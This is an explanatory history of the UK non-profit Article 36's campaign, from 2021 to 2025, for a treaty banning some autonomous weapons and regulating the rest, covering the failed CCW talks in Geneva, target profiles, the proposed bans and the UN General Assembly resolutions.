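# Article 36 and the campaign for a two-tier treaty on autonomous weapons, 2021–2025

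## Article 36 and the failed Geneva conference of December 2021

Article 36 is a small UK non-profit that works on weapons law and policy. It argues for an international treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons systems and regulate the others. It is named after a provision of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, which lawyers call a weapons review.

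Richard Moyes, a director, and Elizabeth Minor, an adviser, write Article 36's policy on autonomous weapons. Moyes had earlier set up bomb-disposal projects for the Mines Advisory Group, a British charity, and co-chaired the Cluster Munition Coalition. Minor has also worked on armed drones and nuclear weapons, according to Forum on the Arms Trade's *Elizabeth Minor*. Governments have paid for part of the organisation's work. Article 36 lists the foreign ministries of Austria, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland among its supporters, along with the Holy See, a British government arms-control centre and the AI company DeepMind, and says it is independent of all of them.

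Article 36 was also a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that by December 2021 had more than 185 non-governmental organisations in 67 countries. Moyes coordinated the coalition until 2024 while working at Article 36, so matching accounts of a meeting from the two bodies are not really independent.

### What makes human control "meaningful"

An autonomous weapons system, once activated, uses sensor data to select and strike targets without further human intervention. One example, the SMArt 155 artillery munition, has been in service for years. It searches the ground below it for something matching a stored description, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and attacks the first match. The commander who orders the shot chooses the area but not the specific vehicle.

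Article 36 used this munition as its main example in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2013 memo for diplomats who were meeting in Geneva that month and considering whether to take up the subject. A year earlier, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic had called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons". Article 36 also wanted a ban on whatever proved unacceptable, but it thought states first had to work out what that was.

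Article 36 reasoned that no government would defend a machine that roamed at will and killed people without reporting to anyone. It was more troubled by a subtler case, in which a person at a console presses a fire button every time a light comes on but knows nothing else about what is happening. That person takes part in every attack and could refuse any of them, but has no basis for deciding. Having a person "in the loop" therefore does little to ensure human control. Article 36 proposed that the delegates ask "what constitutes meaningful human control over individual attacks".

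In the memo, Article 36 examined how armies already control weapons like the SMArt 155 instead of defining "meaningful". It found that armies limit what the sensors will accept as a target, how large an area the weapon searches and for how long. A munition that detects hot engines may pick out a tractor, a lorry or a school bus. If the area is small and fixed and the search is short, a commander can be expected to know what else is there, weigh the danger to civilians as international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) requires, and call off the attack if necessary. The commander cannot do any of this if a weapon with the same sensors and software searches a whole province for a week.

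Article 36 concluded that states should explain in detail how they keep control over the weapons they already own, since a state that does not know what its sensors might mistake for a target can hardly carry out a proper weapons review. It also concluded that states should keep tight limits on the area and duration of a weapon's operation, because otherwise manufacturers and armies would treat each improvement in sensors as a reason to extend them.

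Article 36 says it pioneered the concept of meaningful human control, and the dates are consistent with that claim. IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines* reported that when the coalition launched, Moyes was already asking for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". He was responding to the British government, which had promised human control without defining it. Formal talks among states began only in 2014. By 2021 most of the states in those talks wanted "human control" as the standard, but Canada, Israel, the United States and others kept the term out of any agreed text.

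In its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), the Russian Federation dismissed "meaningful human control" as "generally not relevant to the law" and likely to politicise the discussion. Yet it also wrote that limits on a weapon's targets, duration and area of use could make the weapon more predictable and help it to comply with the law. These are nearly the same limits as those in Article 36's memo. Russia rejected an international rule on them because it held that each state should choose its own forms of control.

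### How a proposal becomes a mandate

The diplomats who received the memo represented parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty that had 125 parties in 2021. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) explains that the convention is a framework. It builds on two general rules of humanitarian law, against indiscriminate attacks and against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and separate protocols apply these rules to particular weapons. For instance, Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons and Protocol IV bans blinding lasers. There are five protocols, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could become the sixth.

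The parties held informal expert meetings on the subject from 2014 to 2016 and then created a Group of Governmental Experts, which began work in 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to delegations from every party. Organizations such as Article 36 may attend and speak, but only states can adopt or block decisions. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them.

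A proposal begins as a paper submitted by one or more states. The group's chair gathers whatever looks acceptable into a draft report, revises it as delegations comment, and asks the group to adopt it. The report may recommend a new mandate, which sets out what the group should do next and for how many days. That recommendation goes to the annual meeting of the parties or, every five years, to a Review Conference, where a committee discusses the wording before the full conference adopts it. The group can begin the new task only after that adoption, and whatever it produces needs the parties' approval.

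Each of these steps requires consensus, which means that states don't vote and a text passes only if none of them objects. A single delegation can therefore force the removal of a sentence in the group, in the committee or on the last afternoon of the conference.

At the 2021 conference the United States defended decision-making by consensus, arguing that multilateralism means recognising differences and continuing to work until everyone can agree. This argument has some merit, because a treaty that none of the main weapons makers joins may not restrain them much. Human Rights Watch (2021) countered with the example of the ban on cluster munitions, which states negotiated outside the CCW in 2008. The United States never joined, but by Human Rights Watch's count it had since launched only one strike with such weapons. One case cannot show that the treaty caused this restraint, but it weakens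 the assumption that treaties have no effect on states that don't join them.

### December 2021

The group's mandate was about to run out in 2021, and the Sixth Review Conference was due in December. The delegations met for twenty days from August on, more than in any earlier year. Their chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, hoped to send the conference an ambitious new mandate and a political declaration recording what states had agreed. Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), says that under the proposed mandate the group would have worked towards an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems". Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021) gives the wording as "negotiate an instrument", and adds that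 the draft report endorsed the two-tier approach of prohibiting some systems and regulating others.

The word "instrument" was deliberately ambiguous. It can mean a treaty, which binds the states that join it, or a non-binding declaration, and Pecsteen openly asked delegations to accept some "constructive ambiguity". The United States objected that the word suggested a treaty. It also considered the draft declaration premature, as did India and Turkey. Russia wanted only to renew the 2019 mandate.

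Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) records that Pecsteen issued revised drafts on 6 and 7 December and a final one on 8 December, the last day. The final draft kept almost none of the original substance. In one of the few surviving paragraphs, the group noted that it had considered various proposals for conclusions and that "no consensus was reached". The group recommended no mandate. Pecsteen put the deleted passages into a non-binding summary under his own name.

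The Review Conference opened on 13 December with nothing from its experts on the main question. Delegates worked out a mandate in closed consultations and brought it to a committee on the 16th. *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* (Acheson, 2021), written for a peace organisation that was following the sessions, reports that nearly every speaker regretted the text and offered to accept it only as a compromise. Austria was not persuaded that something was better than nothing, and warned of protracted discussion.

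The conference adopted the text the next day. It instructed the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", as quoted in the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), and gave it ten days in 2022, though most delegations had wanted fifteen or twenty. The mandate mentioned "the example of existing protocols", so it did not exclude a treaty, but the word "negotiate" had been removed. Boulanin, in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, SIPRI's account of the following year, judges that in substance it mainly rolled over the old mandate. Russia had asked for something close to that. Sixteen states, most of them European, complained in a joint statement that a veto should be a rare last resort.

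Accounts of which states blocked progress all name Russia but differ on the others. Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*, names the same four and the United Kingdom. Stop Killer Robots named Russia, the United States, India and the United Kingdom in relation to the expert group's last day. Klare (2022), in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, singles out Russia and the United States, whereas Boulanin blames Russia and "a handful" of others, India and Cuba in particular.

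Some of this disagreement probably comes from confusing opposition to a treaty with opposition to a particular draft. Cuba is the clearest case, since Human Rights Watch counts it among forty countries that wanted new law. The last consultations were held in private, so the public record does not show who pressed hardest in them.

Campaigners' claim that a "majority" was blocked also needs qualifying. Human Rights Watch could name forty countries, though one of them, China, wanted to ban only the use of such weapons. It added dozens more that had spoken through regional groups or the Non-Aligned Movement. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* gives a figure of 68, which would be just over half of the CCW's parties if all 68 belonged to it. The other camp was certainly smaller. Bruun lists ten states that warned, to varying degrees, against premature regulation,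 including France, Japan, Australia and South Korea.

Among the objectors, Russia held that existing law was sufficient, that autonomy could reduce the errors of tired or frightened operators, and that it was wrong to sort weapons into "good" and "bad" ones to suit certain states. The United States also expected autonomy to make attacks more accurate. AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021) reported that US delegate Josh Dorosin rejected a legally binding instrument and proposed a non-binding code of conduct. India also thought existing law adequate, found Pecsteen's paper too prescriptive and regarded weapons reviews as a national matter. Britain favoured clarifying existing law.

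All sides agreed that humanitarian law applies to these weapons, but they disagreed about what it requires. Austria, Brazil and the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that it requires value judgements that people cannot delegate to a machine. France, Japan, Russia and the United States replied that it does not explicitly require human involvement. If they are right, existing law may be "sufficient" and still let an army remove people from the decision, which Article 36 wanted to prevent. A treaty would largely write down a duty that states already have if Austria's reading is correct. Human Rights Watch saw the disagreement itself as a reason for new rules, and this seems the stronger position, at least for anyone who wants armies to interpret the law in the same way.

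Moyes had expected a poor result. In *CCW Review Conference will provide a foundation for negotiations* (Moyes, 2021), published on the day the conference opened, he predicted that states would "save" the expert group with an unambitious mandate, and that after the collapse of 8 December they could present its survival as a success. Four days later they did more or less that, although few delegations called it a success.

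He advised sympathetic governments to spend little effort on the wording of an inadequate mandate, and none on blaming one another or complaining about procedure. They should use the week to say together, on the record, that they wanted to negotiate a treaty. He argued that speaking together mattered more than the conference's decision, because it would be the foundation for later negotiations whatever the conference decided. The argument is convenient for a campaigner, since no outcome in Geneva could have refuted it. It also depends on states finding another forum, because one objection can block a decision in the CCW however many states support it. When the conference closed, Brazil, Chile and Mexico said they were willing to look outside the CCW, and Klare pointed to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can carry a decision.

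## How the proposed treaty would work

Article 36 had a design for the treaty it wanted governments to demand by the time the Geneva conference failed. Moyes developed the design in two 2019 papers, and *Regulating autonomy in weapons systems* (Minor and Moyes, 2020), an illustrated leaflet published in ten languages, summarized it. The treaty would cover nearly every weapon that uses sensors to find its own targets. In what diplomats call the two-tier approach, it would ban weapons that target people and those that users cannot adequately control, and set rules for using the rest.

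### A wide outer boundary

Most weapons strike at a place and time that a person has chosen, as when a gunner shells a crossroads, even if the gunner has bad information or the shell misses. In Moyes's discussion paper of August 2019, Article 36 contrasted these with weapons that apply force to a "what". The SMArt 155, for example, strikes whatever matches its stored description, and the person who fires it doesn't know exactly where or when it will strike.

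In a policy note that November, Article 36 proposed a scope for the treaty that included all of these weapons. The treaty would apply wherever a weapon uses force on the basis of sensor data, without a person evaluating the data or setting the time and place. This includes landmines, naval mines, certain torpedoes and the guns that shoot down missiles, and a weapon does not need to use AI to be covered. In a May submission to the UN Secretary-General, Article 36 (2024) added that the treaty should regulate a process rather than a type of object. An armed drone would not be covered while an operator directs it against a specific target, but it would be once a separate computer and sensor system supplies its targets.

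Germany had proposed a much narrower treaty, covering only systems that work out their own goals. Moyes agreed that a treaty should probably ban such systems, but a treaty about them alone would leave out all the weapons that need limits rather than a ban. Other states preferred to speak only of "lethal" systems, the CCW's official term. Minor (2023), in *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, told a British parliamentary inquiry that any weapon can kill, so lethality does not distinguish a particular kind.

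### Target profiles

Moyes calls the stored description a target profile, a term he borrowed from the defence sector. It is the set of sensor conditions under which a system will apply force. He explained it with landmines. The law defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode from "the presence, proximity or contact of a person", but no ordinary mine detects a person. In a common type, a weight of more than about 10 kg compresses a spring and sets off the charge. Many things besides the intended enemy soldiers weigh that much, including children, farm animals and vehicles.

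A mine meant for vehicles might need a weight of 150 kg to set it off. Its target profile is narrower than that of an anti-personnel mine because fewer things weigh that much, but a bus or a loaded cart will trigger it as well as a tank. During the talks on the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, and later in the CCW, states argued over how to deal with anti-vehicle mines whose fuzes or anti-tampering devices were so sensitive that a person might set them off. Moyes took this as evidence that a treaty can regulate target profiles.

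A profile only approximates what its designer had in mind. Some profiles are close approximations. For example, a weapon that responds to the recorded sound of particular enemy ships will find few other matches. A profile based on engine heat also matches civilian vehicles, so a commander who uses such a weapon against armoured vehicles has to know how many civilian ones are in the area. Suppose the area holds three armoured vehicles and nine civilian ones, and the weapon is equally likely to come across any of them first. A single shot then has one chance in four of hitting a military target. If the weapon strikes four different vehicles, on average three will be civilian. Moyes made the same point without the figures, and added that testers who try such a weapon only on armoured vehicles should not tell a commander that it attacks only armoured vehicles.

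### The ban on anti-personnel systems

Article 36's proposed treaty would ban every system that uses sensors to identify people as targets. Minor described these to the parliamentary inquiry as systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", wording that follows the legal definition of an anti-personnel mine. The leaflet, which also circulated as Stop Killer Robots' *Regulating Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, gives the Super aEgis II sentry gun as an example. The treaty would prohibit the gun's automatic mode, in which it fires on sensing a person, but would not cover the gun at all when an operator decides on each shot. The ban would not apply to a weapon that targets tanks and kills the crew, because Moyes objected to using profiles of people to select targets, not to every weapon that harms people.

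One argument for the ban is that autonomous weapons may fail to recognize soldiers whom the law protects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch (2026) both support the ban, and the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains the difficulty. Nobody may attack a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, but there is no single agreed sign of surrender. Belgium and France read a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a request to talk. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may produce much the same sensor readings as one who is about to shoulder a rifle. A soldier can also become protected within seconds, long after the commander activated the weapon.

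Moyes considered a weaker rule that would allow anti-personnel systems wherever an army had kept civilians out. This rule would not protect wounded or surrendering soldiers. In a November 2019 briefing for Article 36, Maya Brehm warned that it might also harm civilians. Anyone who strayed into the zone would have to show that they were not a target, although the law requires the attacker to determine whether they are one.

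Where civilians are present, a sensor cannot measure whether someone is a combatant. A tank is a military object wherever it stands, but Stop Killer Robots (2025) pointed out that there is no "stable and universal" profile of a combatant. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The thief loses protection from attack during the theft if they are helping the enemy, but not if they mean to keep the weapons, and both cases look the same on camera.

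Designers would therefore have to rely on proxies such as clothing, behaviour or age, which introduces bias. Brehm's example was the "signature strike", in which drone crews attack groups of unidentified men because the men show traits associated with terrorists. Even though people make those decisions, civilian men of fighting age lose some of their protection. A system that learned its profile from data could pick up the same proxy without anyone having chosen it. Moyes noted that humanitarian law does not explicitly forbid using age, race or gender to identify combatants in a war between states.

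Moyes objected to anti-personnel systems on grounds of dignity, because they reduce a person to a few data points and kill whoever produces them. He thought this wrong even when the system makes no mistake and the person is a soldier and a lawful target. Long-range artillery also kills people whom nobody has looked at, but according to Brehm, people who decide on an artillery attack can consider those it will hit and may choose to spare even a lawful target, whereas with a target profile that decision is made in advance.

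### Would machines make fewer mistakes?

These arguments leave open how well human soldiers do by comparison. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, written in 2013, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose work the US Army partly funded, argued that fear, anger and the wish for revenge lead soldiers to kill civilians. A robot has none of these emotions, he argued, and because it need not protect itself, it can hold fire when a target is uncertain. It may also have better sensors, and it need not share the human failing of distorting new information to fit existing beliefs, to which Arkin attributed the USS *Vincennes*'s shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. He concluded that if robots ever came to obey the law of war better than soldiers do, armies might have a moral duty to use them.

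Arkin conceded that telling targets apart and recognising people who are wounded or surrendering were among the "profound technological challenges" still to solve. He expected success "not soon and not easily", and supported a moratorium in the meantime. He and Article 36 therefore disagreed more about whether the prohibition should ever end than about what armies should do next.

Article 36 published a reply, *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?*, by James Dawes (2022), a human rights scholar who has studied war criminals. Dawes drew on decades of research that found that the perpetrators of atrocities are ordinary people. The systems that trained them set them apart, and the same systems will build and program autonomous weapons. He added that most harm to civilians comes from accumulated "collateral damage" and mistakes. A weapon that strikes more targets over a wider area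 can multiply both.

Dawes argues persuasively against the idea that robots would end war crimes, but Arkin's claim was more modest. He too listed weak leadership, unclear orders and dehumanising language among the causes of atrocities, and argued only that machines might do better than soldiers in narrow settings. The *Vincennes* case was a mistake, not an atrocity, so research on atrocities does not address it. Dawes's point about scale comes closer to addressing it, because a weapon that makes half as many errors per strike but strikes three times as often will do more harm in total.

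Moyes had already examined a simple version of the weapon Arkin hoped for, one that holds fire when it recognises an ambulance. Many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, and their markings may be hard to see. More seriously, the law presumes that people and objects are civilian unless evidence shows otherwise, and a weapon that spares only what it recognises as protected reverses that presumption. Moyes also expected armies to use such a weapon in places where they would otherwise have held back from attacking. He was less concerned about a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft crosses its path, because few things can appear there and radar can identify them.

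The technology has advanced since 2013, and Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that machine learning now allows systems to recognise targets in more changeable surroundings. A ban based only on what machines cannot do would lose its justification as they improved. Dawes tried to avoid this problem by arguing that even a weapon that never confused a civilian with a soldier would reduce people to categories, and so preserve a condition in which atrocities grow. Anyone who takes this view has to accept that if the weapon really did spare civilians, some of them would die because of the ban.

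The ICRC has a more practical argument, based on landmines. Armies could in theory have used anti-personnel mines lawfully but overwhelmingly did not, so a flat ban protects people better than a rule that relies on careful use. This seems the best reason for a ban now, since it doesn't require predicting how good the machines will become. It is a weaker reason for a permanent ban, because Arkin's case was that robots might improve, which a buried mine cannot do.

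### The ban on systems that users cannot control

A German army paper of October 2019 suggested that a ban on lethal anti-personnel systems would be enough. Brehm disagreed, because weapons that target objects raise many of the same concerns and can also kill the people inside a building or vehicle. Article 36 therefore proposed a further ban, on systems too complex or unpredictable for meaningful human control. A clear example is a weapon whose target profile changes after activation, since the commander would have judged the attack lawful based on a profile the weapon no longer used. The leaflet also lists the Terminator, which would fall under both bans.

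Machine learning is a harder case. Engineers may train a system on images of enemy tanks until it recognises them reliably, yet still not know which features it relies on, and therefore what else it might mistake for a tank. Its false matches may look nothing like a tank to a person.

Article 36's position on machine-learned profiles has shifted. The November 2019 note proposed banning those built "such that commanders do not know" what will set the weapon off. The leaflet, still circulating in 2021, was blunter and listed "black box" systems as prohibited, with machine-learned profiles as an example. The May 2024 submission leaves the question open. It proposes requiring users to sufficiently understand a system and banning systems that do not allow this. Whether a machine-learned tank profile would be allowed depends on how the technique works and how the weapon uses its output.

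The submission presents this as a matter of setting general rules first and addressing particular technologies afterwards, and its underlying concern is the same as in 2019. Even so, the practical effect is considerable. A rule about understanding can allow a learned profile that engineers have tested thoroughly, and it will not become outdated as quickly as a list of forbidden techniques. But it would leave much of the hard decision to weapons reviews, which each state carries out for itself. Moyes warned in 2019 that national reviews could not create a shared standard without further law. The treaty would supply that law, but two armies could still reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon.

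### Rules for the remaining weapons

A weapon that neither ban covers would remain legal, but its users would have to meet requirements called positive obligations. Under the 2024 submission, they would have to sufficiently understand the system, including what will trigger it, and sufficiently evaluate the place where they plan to use it. They would also have to limit the area and duration of its operation enough to apply existing law meaningfully. A system that nobody could use in line with these obligations would fall under the ban on uncontrollable systems.

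The limits on area and duration would fill a gap in humanitarian law, which requires a judgement about each attack but gives no guidance on how large or how long an attack may be. Without such limits, a commander could call a week-long search a single attack and judge it only once. In 2019 Moyes also suggested that commanders should make the judgement shortly before the weapon starts searching, control the number of strikes, and never rely on the weapon itself to detect and avoid civilians.

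Brimstone, an anti-tank missile, would come under these rules. A crew can release it into a set area, where it searches for objects with a particular signature. The leaflet's rules would allow this if the missile is sufficiently predictable and the crew keeps enough control over where and for how long it searches. Moyes also suggested a stricter rule for weapons whose target profiles match both military and civilian objects, which would forbid their use wherever the two are mixed.

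The rules would also cover Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships from missiles. According to Sari, it entered service with the US Navy in 1980 and more than twenty other states have adopted it. It detects a threat, tracks it, fires and checks the result without operator input during the engagement. Some governments fear that a treaty covering such "defensive" systems might ban them, and some prefer the word "lethal" partly for this reason. Article 36 replied in 2024 that crews can understand what triggers an anti-missile system and control where and for how long it runs. Because these systems also target weapons rather than people, neither ban would apply to them.

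This addresses the fear of a ban if states adopt Article 36's version of the treaty. Article 36 says the obligations it proposes match what armed forces already do with these systems, but a treaty would make that practice legally binding. A navy would then have less freedom to run its guns for longer or with less supervision.

Much would depend on how strictly each army interpreted the word "sufficiently", because Article 36 specifies no maximum area or number of hours. Moyes considered limits on the number and size of strikes, but decided that any figure would probably be arbitrary for such a wide range of weapons. He was probably right, since an hour may be far too long in a city and harmless in mid-ocean.

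Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The ICRC thinks commanders have to do this before they activate the weapon, by anticipating every strike it might make. Sari argues that the duty concerns the actual object under attack, which nobody knows until the weapon has found it. If so, limits on area and duration reduce what a commander has to foresee but cannot complete the verification. Either a person would have to watch closely enough to verify the target and stop the strike, or the machine would have to do part of the verifying. Article 36 does not want machines to take over legal judgements.

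### AI that recommends targets

The treaty would not cover software that only recommends targets. If a program sorts through surveillance data and proposes a building to bomb, and an officer then orders the strike, a person has set the time and place. The ICRC likewise does not count a system with a human decision-maker as an autonomous weapon.

Article 36 took up these programs separately. On 27 March 2026, in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) called on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place. The rules they want would bar AI from being the primary basis for a decision about life and death, let people refuse to have their personal data enter military systems, and require states to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm these cause. In June, a wider coalition urged states to end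 the use of AI in military targeting (JURIST, *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards*, 2026).

Some states say that these tools can protect civilians, and the ICRC partly agrees. Software can collect information about where civilians are and suggest a means of attack that endangers fewer of them. But people under time pressure tend to approve whatever a machine proposes. Guyot and Moyes reply that the tools have so far led to more attacks with little human evaluation, though they give no figures.

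Article 36 had described the weak point of this division in 2013 with its example of the person at the fire button. An army could put such a person in front of a targeting program and claim that the treaty did not apply. In its August comments on a draft text, Article 36 (2024) supported wording meant to close "loopholes" and insisted that states must not permit any use of force without meaningful human control. But the treaty's detailed obligations would still apply only to autonomous weapons systems. An officer who approved a list of targets without checking it might break existing humanitarian law but would probably not break the treaty.

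## Taking the issue to the UN General Assembly, 2022–2025

All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly, and none has a veto there. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on draft resolutions each autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes on them again in December. These resolutions are not legally binding, but a majority can use one to open treaty negotiations, as it did in 2016 for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The resulting treaty binds the states that join it.

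Campaigners wanted the Assembly to do the same for autonomous weapons. Between 2023 and 2025 it adopted three resolutions on the subject by very large majorities. The resolutions led to a report, two days of talks and a request that the diplomats in Geneva finish their work, but not to negotiations.

### The argument over the forum

Article 36's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2024) makes its fullest case for leaving the CCW. Article 36 argued that a minority would keep using the consensus rule there to block any real restriction, while the parties could renew their discussions "under different guises indefinitely". It wanted negotiations that started from a draft, had a deadline and could not be vetoed. These could take place in the General Assembly or in a free-standing process among willing states.

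The Assembly would also bring in more countries. The CCW had 128 parties in 2024, so about a third of UN members were outside it. Article 36 pointed to the Caribbean and the Pacific, whose governments have shown strong interest in regulation, though many have not joined the convention or have no diplomats in Geneva.

Russia voted against the 2024 resolution. Its delegate argued, in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), that the Geneva expert group already included all the key states working on the technology and balanced humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. The delegate added that a "parallel discussion track" in New York could undermine the group's efforts to find consensus. This argument was not very persuasive, because Russia had itself blocked much of what the group tried to agree.

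The same argument is harder to dismiss when it comes from governments that had worked with the group's chairs. In May 2025 Australia spoke for 21 states, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, in *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Australian Mission to the United Nations, 2025). They said that the Geneva group had the necessary military, technical and legal expertise and offered the best chance of an outcome that all states might accept, and that a process elsewhere "would take us backwards rather than forwards". States outside the CCW could already attend as observers, they added, though observers have no part in the decisions.

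The nuclear ban treaty gives some support to this view. It had 74 parties by October 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), but no nuclear-armed state has joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons might achieve more, even if the main producers stayed out, because far more countries are likely to acquire such weapons. The Austrian diplomat Kmentt (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, expects them to sell fairly cheaply and spread easily. If he is right, rules that bound only the buyers would still limit how many armies used them and how.

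Article 36 agreed that the participation of states with military interests in these weapons was important, but argued that the CCW could not deliver even the restrictions that some of those states wanted. That is hard to dispute given the record of 2021, but it leaves open whether a strong treaty with few military powers would protect more people than a weak text with all of them.

Austria, which led the work in the Assembly, had a more modest aim than Article 36. Kmentt, one of the architects of the nuclear ban treaty, argued that a single forum was not enough. He wanted the Assembly to take up subjects that received little attention in Geneva, such as human rights and the spread of these weapons to armed groups, and to press the expert group for results. He still hoped that negotiations would be based on the group's text.

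### From Geneva to the first resolution

The expert group had one more chance in 2022, at a session from 25 to 29 July. Its Brazilian chair, Ambassador Damico, proposed a short set of substantive conclusions, but almost all of them had been removed by the last evening. Acheson (2022), in *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 10*, reports that the final text no longer contained any conclusions about what kinds of human control were necessary or how states might achieve them. It affirmed humanitarian law, briefly acknowledged ethical perspectives and listed the types of proposals that delegations had discussed. Russia tried to exclude non-governmental organisations from the evening meeting, arguing that it was informal, but the chair refused.

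Article 36's *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* (2022) blamed Russia for the outcome but was almost as critical of some governments that said they wanted progress. Norway, the Netherlands, Germany and four others had circulated a paper asking the chair to describe the CCW as the only appropriate forum. The United States did not support the proposal, and the discussion took half a day. Article 36 thought these diplomats were "handcuffing themselves to less progressive partners" when their own political leaders had called for action. It wondered whether states should spend more than $300,000 on meetings that could agree only that they had happened. This was a slight exaggeration, since the group adopted a report, though it contained little new.

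Three months later, on 21 October, Austria delivered the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) to the First Committee on behalf of 70 states. The signatories included the United States, Britain, France and Germany, along with many governments that wanted a treaty. Russia, China, India and Israel did not sign. The signatories reported growing agreement on an approach that would prohibit systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulate others. They also wanted "internationally agreed rules and limits".

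Austria had kept the wording loose enough for all 70 states to accept. The "rules and measures" in the statement could be principles or good practices as well as legal limits, and the signatories asked for human "control, judgement and involvement" without choosing among them. They did not mention a ban on anti-personnel systems. Kimball (2022) notes in *U.S. Joins Call for Limits on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that France, Britain and the United States continued to support the Geneva group in their own speeches that month.

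Article 36's *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons* (2022) acknowledged that the joint statement left open the legal form and the forum. Article 36 welcomed the fact that NATO members had joined supporters of a treaty, which they had rarely done in Geneva. It urged states to choose in 2023 between a free-standing process and a UN mandate to negotiate, but they chose neither.

In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric gave the campaign a deadline when they asked world leaders to start negotiating a treaty and finish by 2026, according to UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*. Neither could convene negotiations, and the date did not bind any government. Guterres repeated it in a message to diplomats in May 2025. In August 2026 he and Spoljaric were still saying that "negotiations must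 begin now", in a joint statement quoted in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Only four months of the year remained, which was too little time to negotiate a treaty of any substance.

The Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, 78/241, on 22 December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to UN General Assembly records. The resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), stressed an "urgent need" to address the dangers, "in particular" through the Geneva group. It asked Guterres to collect the views of governments, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry and to report on them within a year. The Assembly also put the subject on its agenda for 2024. The resolution did not call for a treaty or include the two-tier approach or the 2026 deadline.

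### The Vienna conference

While governments were preparing their submissions, Austria held a conference in Vienna called "Humanity at the Crossroads" on 29 and 30 April 2024. More than 1,000 people attended, including officials from 144 states, making it the largest meeting on autonomous weapons outside the UN up to then, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* (2024). The Austrian foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, said this was "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation".

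Moyes spoke on an expert panel about the rules Article 36 proposed. Minor pressed for negotiations, arguing that if states made no law, the countries that used autonomous weapons would set the norms through practice. In *Remarks to Vienna conference on autonomous weapons and the challenge of regulation*, Minor (2024) asked willing governments to start where "a highly militarised minority" could not block them.

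Austria had decided in advance not to negotiate a final document. Instead, the chair would write a summary and send it to Guterres, as Kmentt explained at an event described in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a page from VCDNP, a Vienna disarmament centre. In the summary, Schallenberg found a "strong convergence" on banning systems that cannot comply with international law or are ethically unacceptable, and on regulating the rest. He also affirmed a "strong commitment to work with urgency" for an international legal instrument. DailyAI (2024) attributed that commitment to "the group", as if the whole conference had made it.

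Austria invited states to associate themselves with the summary's key points, and 40 did, according to Austria (2025). That was fewer than three in ten of those present. These states gave political support to Austria's conclusions, including the aim of a legal instrument, but took on no legal duty. The sentence about an instrument did not specify where states should negotiate one.

States still disagreed about where to negotiate. Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*, reported that most states at the conference appeared to favour a treaty, preferably through the Assembly, while Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Turkey, Britain and the United States preferred the CCW. He listed Germany among the supporters of a treaty. A year later Germany joined the 21 states that opposed a process outside Geneva, so it evidently supported a treaty but not a new forum.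 Governments in that position could not be counted as votes for an Assembly negotiation.

### A report and two days of talks

Guterres published his report in August 2024. Human Rights Watch (2024) counted 58 submissions, some of them joint, from more than 73 countries, and 33 from the ICRC and civil society groups. *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Klare and Liang, 2024) cites a Stop Killer Robots analysis, which found that 47 of the 58 supported some form of prohibition or regulation. China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, Britain and the United States were opposed to a treaty or undecided.

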